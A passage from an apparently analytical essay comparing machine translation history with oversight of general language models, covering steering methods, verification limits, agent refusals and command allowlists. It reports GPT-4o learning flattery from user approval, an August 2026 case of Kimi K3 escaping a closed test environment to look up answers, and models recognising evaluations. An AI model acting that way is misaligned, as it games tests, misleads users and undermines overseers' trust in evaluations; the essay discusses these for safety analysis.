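and is 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with 2, 1 and 2 points scores 1.5. An answer that mentions the concept constantly but ignores the request scores nothing.

Prompting, which meant asking for the concept, gave the best results. Fine-tuning came next, and sparse autoencoders did much worse. A person could find a feature with a convincing label, but strengthening it often failed to produce a good answer about the concept. SYSTRAN's coders could more reliably repair a problem they had diagnosed from the SQ printout.

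Later work has partly restored the case for sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench understated how well the autoencoders could perform. They selected and labelled features using examples already marked for the concept. With these features, the autoencoders came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains small additional tables of weights. The selected features also had surprisingly strong effects that matched their labels, even when they used only the parts of their method meant for interpreting features.

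The features were therefore more useful than AxBench had suggested, but researchers needed a better way to choose them. Prompting probably still leads on this benchmark, since it had beaten fine-tuning there. It also needs no access to the model's internals. Activation steering may be worth the extra effort where a user could easily override an instruction, or where a prompt already contains too many rules. AxBench tested neither case, and adding a concept to an answer is a different task from preventing harmful behaviour.

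Full access to a model also does not guarantee an explanation of its behaviour. OpenAI had the weights, the training data and the test results for its April update, but its account still only listed training changes that "may have played a part" in the model's flattery. It did not explain how the model had arrived at any particular flattering answer.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Readers who know both languages can compare a translation with its source and find a missing clause or a reversed meaning, even if they disagree about style. Some work by general models can be checked even more strictly, since a program can verify every step of a formal proof and a developer can run code against tests. But someone who asks a model whether to leave a job has no source text to check the answer against. In the GPT-4o case, users' own approval became part of the standard, and the model learned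 to produce answers they approved of.

This limits how far methods from machine translation apply to general models. Counting regressions, measuring terminology and detecting hallucinations all depend on somebody being able to say what the output should have been. These methods should be most useful in tasks that also have a source, such as extracting data from a document or summarising it.

Another difference is that an agent takes actions. A post-editor can correct a translation before anyone uses it, but an agent may delete a file or send a payment before anyone reads its report. Constantin describes a case from August 2026 in which Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment and looked up the answers online, which a translation system had no way to do.

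General models may also recognise when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use well above chance, though less reliably than people. A model that can do this may behave better in tests than in real use. The US Air Force could trust its comparator because SYSTRAN translated a sentence the same way regardless of who would read the result. Developers of a general model need additional evidence, such as records of real use or tests that are very hard to distinguish from real use.

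Translation systems also had few determined opponents. Protesters may have fed "Mordor" to Google Translate, but nobody had much reason to trick METEO into translating an unsuitable sentence. People do try to get forbidden help from general models. If the weights are open, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, they can also change the model itself, and its developer can no longer recall copies, restrict access to them or update their safeguards. OpenAI, by contrast, could withdraw its update within a day because the model ran on its own computers.

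### Sutton, Church and the case for fixed components

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, is the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI systems. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built in such knowledge, which helped at first and satisfied them. Progress then slowed, and general methods that could use more computation eventually performed far better. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning.

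Sutton's account fits the history of machine translation accuracy well. SYSTRAN's progress slowed, and neural networks and then language models overtook it. Language models also restored some control, since users can now ask for a style in plain words. A developer who believes Sutton might therefore wait for better models instead of building elaborate controls that will soon be obsolete.

Sutton's argument, however, is about ability and has little bearing on guarantees. If average compliance rises from 95% to 99%, an operator still does not know which answers contain the remaining errors. Greater general ability also does not always improve compliance. In DATAmundi's tests, older models followed a glossary better than newer ones given the same standard prompts.

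Kenneth Church, a computational linguist who helped revive statistical methods around 1990, argued in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) that the field had since taken them too far. Church described researchers as swinging between data and theory about every twenty years. Church thought the statistical generation had sensibly started with the easier problems, but expected the easy gains to run out. Students would then face the harder problems without having learned the old objections to simple statistical methods. One of these was Noam Chomsky's argument that models based on short word sequences cannot capture grammatical links between distant words.

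The 2017 comparison by Burchardt and colleagues partly tests this warning. The rule-based system Lucy did far better than Google's phrase-based system on questions and on words that belong together but are far apart in a sentence. Church was right that the objection still mattered. But Google's neural system did better than Lucy, so a more powerful learning method solved much of the problem, as Sutton would have predicted. The theory correctly identified the weakness, but that did not make hand-written grammar the best cure. This reading draws on evidence that neither Church nor Sutton had discussed.

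A different proposal uses learned models for the difficult work and surrounds them with simpler components that people can inspect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an ambitious version with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. The proof is only as good as the mathematical model and the specification, and nobody knows how to write either one completely for an assistant that gives personal advice.

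Simpler components can enforce narrower rules, but as in hybrid translation systems, they have to run last. For an agent, this means a program that checks the model's commands before they run and refuses any that are not on a list. Such a list may be easier to write than a grammar, since computer commands, unlike natural sentences, have a fixed form. The program would not need to judge the model's reasons, but it would miss harm done through permitted commands, just as a check on a storm's name in a translation misses a wrong verb.

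Refusals disrupt an agent's work more than they disrupted METEO's translation of weather forecasts, because an agent's steps depend on one another. A translator could fill in a sentence that METEO had refused without affecting the others. If a program refused 20% of steps at random, about METEO's refusal rate for words, an agent would complete a ten-step task without human help only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At a refusal rate of 1%, it would complete about 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. An operator could reduce the disruption by requiring human approval only for irreversible actions and letting the agent retry the rest.
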